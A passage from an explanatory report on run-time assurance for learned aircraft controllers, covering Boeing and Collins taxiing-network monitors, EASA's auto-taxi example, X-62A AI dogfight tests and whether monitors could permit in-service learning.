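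The table assumes that the angle stays at 10 degrees during the delay, but a faulty controller may keep turning the aircraft until the switch cuts it off. If it turned the aircraft another 10 degrees in that second, the drift at 10 m/s would grow from 6.1 to 11.1 metres, and no safe trigger point would remain. At 5 m/s, there would still be a safe trigger point at 6.6 metres. Designers therefore have to plan for the worst command the controller could issue, as NASA's F-15 team did.

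An early trigger will sometimes stop the aircraft when nothing is wrong. ASTM advises designers to define an acceptable rate of false alarms and choose the threshold to meet it.

### Boeing's taxiing network

Boeing has studied an experimental system that steers an unmanned aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A camera on the wing, pointed towards the nose, sends 360-by-200-pixel colour images to a neural network with more than two million weights, according to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). Engineers train the network offline to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the line (the heading error). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands.

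Each picture contains 216,000 numbers, so nobody can check every input as researchers did for ACAS Xu. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for failures instead. They described runway scenes in a special programming language, generated tests from them in the X-Plane flight simulator, and looked for the causes when the aircraft performed badly. Retraining the network on these results eliminated several kinds of failure and improved the whole system's performance, but such a search cannot rule out other failures.

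Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, built a run-time assurance system around the network. DARPA, the US defence research agency, partly funded the work. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) gives two requirements: keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and minimise unnecessary stops on the runway. These conflict, because a monitor that stopped the aircraft in every doubtful case would satisfy only the first.

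The design uses four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Adds up velocity measurements to estimate the cross-track error | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to reset the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best recent estimate | When neither of the others is available |
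| Confidence | Checks whether the current picture resembles the training data | To resume normal operation after a slowdown or stop |

A selector picks the position monitor with the most trustworthy estimate. Another program, the contingency manager, then chooses a normal, slow or halt command based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, as the table of taxi speeds shows, and gives the network time to recover from a bad estimate.

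Slowing also gives the monitor more time when the estimates are getting worse. Suppose the inertial sensor has a constant error of 0.02 m/s². The resulting position error is half the sensor error multiplied by the square of the time, so it reaches 4 metres after 20 seconds. At 10 m/s, the monitor in the earlier example would then have to stop an aircraft on the centreline. At 5 m/s, it would not have to do so until about 28 seconds had passed.

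Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code matches them. The proof covers the logic of choosing and switching, but not the accuracy of the sensors or the choice of limits.

### Tests with deliberately bad networks

To test the design, the Collins team trained networks badly on purpose. One learned only from morning pictures and then ran at 16:00, and another learned only from afternoon pictures and then ran at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to maintain safety in both cases.

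The wider research team also tried its methods in Boeing's simulator and on a small aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the aircraft detected and steered around an obstacle, and stopped when the camera's view was obscured. These tests show that the parts can work together on real hardware. But the team had designed the faults, and a few demonstrations cannot establish how often the monitors would miss other faults.

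Cofer's more basic doubt is whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, as long as GPS works. But if GPS were always accurate enough, a conventional controller could steer by it without the network. The network is most useful where GPS is poor. There, the system depends on an inertial estimate that soon drifts or on a vision monitor that glare or a dirty lens can affect along with the network.

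The confidence monitor cannot fill this gap. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) warn in *GURU* that a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never met. Their company, MSBAI, sells an architecture based on this principle, but the warning matches Daedalean's experience, where the network's error margins were far too narrow on new runways. Collins uses its confidence monitor only to decide when the network may resume, but a mistake there would return control to a network that is still wrong.

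*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins later applied the approach to avoiding other aircraft. The monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and can replace the network's plan with one from a conventional planner. The team tested this with a defective network and with a moving storm in the way. Separately, Collins and Boeing researchers used a formal verification tool on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network turned away correctly from a nearby aircraft flying in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

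### The auto-taxi example in EASA's guidance

Boeing has also worked with EASA on a more ambitious system, which appears as an example in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper. The system listens to the ground controller's radio instructions, reads them back and plans a route. Once the pilots have confirmed the route, it operates the engines, nosewheel and brakes. A laser scanner detects obstacles, and the aircraft stops, follows them or goes around them. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan, but the system is still experimental.

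In this example, the pilots are both monitor and backup. They watch the system and can override or disconnect it at any time. EASA places the system at Level 2A, the lower half of Level 2, because people keep authority over everything except the radio readback, which the system sends without their approval. The example assumes taxi speeds of up to 30 knots, and 10 knots in turns. If the pilots need three seconds to react, the earlier calculation suggests that they could correct a 10-degree error comfortably at 10 knots but not at 30.

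EASA treats an automatic monitor as an addition to learning assurance. Under its objective SRM-01, an applicant completes the work on data, training and explanations, then decides whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection. The paper's worked example concludes that Daedalean's landing system does not need one. At NASA's Ames Research Center, He and Schumann similarly pair run-time monitoring of a centreline-tracking network with statistical analysis meant to support EASA's objectives.

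### The X-62A and its learned pilots

The US Air Force has let learned controllers fly a much faster aircraft. Its Test Pilot School runs experiments on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, programs trained by reinforcement learning flew it for more than 17 hours. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights for the agency's air combat programme by September 2023. That month the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, with nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy*, calls this the first dogfight between a human and an AI.

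The programs, usually called agents, learned in simulators on the ground. The first flights revealed differences between the simulator and the real aircraft, so engineers corrected and retrained the agents between flights, then loaded the new versions. Over the 21 flights they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Civil certification does not allow offline retraining at this speed.

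The protection came from outside the agents. Safety pilots on board could disconnect them and fly the aircraft with its normal controls. The aircraft could also disengage the experimental controls automatically when it exceeded set limits, and the agents had to respect the safety rules that pilots follow in practice combat. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence.

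The safety pilots could not have prevented every kind of error. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 mph cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, less time than the pilot in the taxiing example needed to react. At that speed, safety has to depend mostly on limits set beforehand.

The experiments have since moved to real sensors. According to Army Recognition, Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School flew an agent that performed missile-evasion manoeuvres in a project called Have Remy. In April 2026 the X-62A flew Have Heat, a series of tests in which an agent used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a live target aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that engineers added outside developers' software,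 along with safety constraints, within three months. The next step is to fit a modern radar, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

These were experimental military flights with trained test crews, and no civil authority certified the agents. They show that engineers can replace a learned controller frequently if a separate system and a pilot can take over. They provide no evidence about a controller that changes during a flight.

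### Whether a monitor could replace the freeze

Many supporters of run-time assurance hope that it will make changes to the complex function easier to approve. ASTM lists faster redesign of that function, during and after certification, among the benefits of its standard. In 2020, Cofer described the goal as persuading the FAA to accept unmanned aircraft whose complex functions evolve without recertification. Collins Aerospace lists safety "in the presence of learning and adaptation" among its project's aims.

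The appendices to F3269 include examples of software that learns in flight. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, describes an autopilot that improves its flying as it operates. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot as a second line of defence. Suresh Kannan, one of Nagarajan's co-authors, describes an experimental unmanned aircraft that has flown in various forms for two decades. Its neural network learns the differences between the designers' model of the aircraft and the real one, and a human safety pilot takes over if it behaves badly.

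The F-16's ground collision system is a loose precedent for keeping a monitor's certification when the controller changes. Pilots pick up and lose habits throughout their careers, and nobody recertifies the system each time. The Collins tests also support this approach, because the same monitors handled two different faulty networks without any information about what was wrong with either.

However, a changing controller can weaken the safety argument even if the monitor stays the same. Let d be how often per hour the controller needs rescuing, and q the chance that the monitor, switch or backup fails when needed. The rate of accidents is then roughly

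d × q.

If an approved controller needs rescuing once in 10,000 hours and the rescue fails once in 100,000 attempts, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the accepted rate for a catastrophic failure. If the controller then learns behaviour that triggers a rescue every hour, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵, although every verified part is unchanged. For the safety argument to hold whatever the controller learns, the designer has to assume constant misbehaviour, and then the rescue may fail only once in a billion attempts. A manufacturer could instead limit the rate of rescues, for example by restoring the original weights when rescues become too frequent, but it would have to verify that mechanism too.

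A monitor also checks only the quantities its designers chose. An aircraft can follow the centreline perfectly into a parked vehicle, or down the wrong taxiway, without triggering Collins's position monitors. The F-15's safeguards did not measure its stability margin. Even a frozen controller can have faults that its monitor does not detect, but engineers can look for them before release, whereas a controller that keeps learning can develop them later.

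Some functions have no safe backup. An aircraft on a taxiway can safely stop, and a landing aircraft can often climb away and try again, but a pilotless aircraft without enough fuel for another approach cannot. The F-15 could return to its conventional control laws because its failures were simulated. A real aircraft too damaged for those laws would gain the most from adaptation, but it would lie outside the coverage that F3269 allows. The German Aerospace Center's design for an unmanned cargo aircraft, another example in the standard, handles this by ending the flight if the aircraft crosses a virtual fence. That is acceptable only because nobody is on board and the route avoids populated areas.

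Frequent switching is a hazard in itself. If the controller keeps letting the aircraft drift towards the threshold and the backup keeps pulling it back, the aircraft may lurch back and forth, so ASTM advises designers to prevent this. They can return control to the main controller only when the aircraft is well inside the threshold, but a controller that learns may settle near the threshold more often than the version they tested. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) treats the decision to switch as a trade-off, because recovery is safe but disruptive. In its experiments, a learned switching rule beat a human-designed one, but using it would put a second learned component in the part that has to be verified.

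Pilots would also face a system whose behaviour shifts. EASA's auto-taxi example makes them responsible for understanding what the system intends to do and for intervening when necessary. If it starts braking later than it did last month, or brakes differently on two aircraft of the same type, their training no longer matches its behaviour. A new frozen version can behave just as differently from the old one, but the airline knows when the change happens and can brief its crews.

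### What regulators have accepted

As of early December 2026, no civil aviation authority appears to have approved a function that keeps learning in service on the basis of a run-time monitor. Vukas's learning autopilot is an example in a non-mandatory appendix, not an FAA approval. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. EASA's ban on learning in service, as the agency described it to Halldale, makes no exception for monitored components.

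Run-time assurance has better prospects with frozen networks. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. For an offline update, the manufacturer could keep the approved monitor and backup, test the new network on the ground, and show that it does not trigger the backup more often than the old one. That would take fewer test cases than proving the network safe on its own, because the safety argument would rest partly on the monitor and backup. Hook and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Nagarajan and colleagues, also suggest that the unverified component need not be treated as a complete black box. An applicant could then claim partial credit for whatever development evidence exists for the network.
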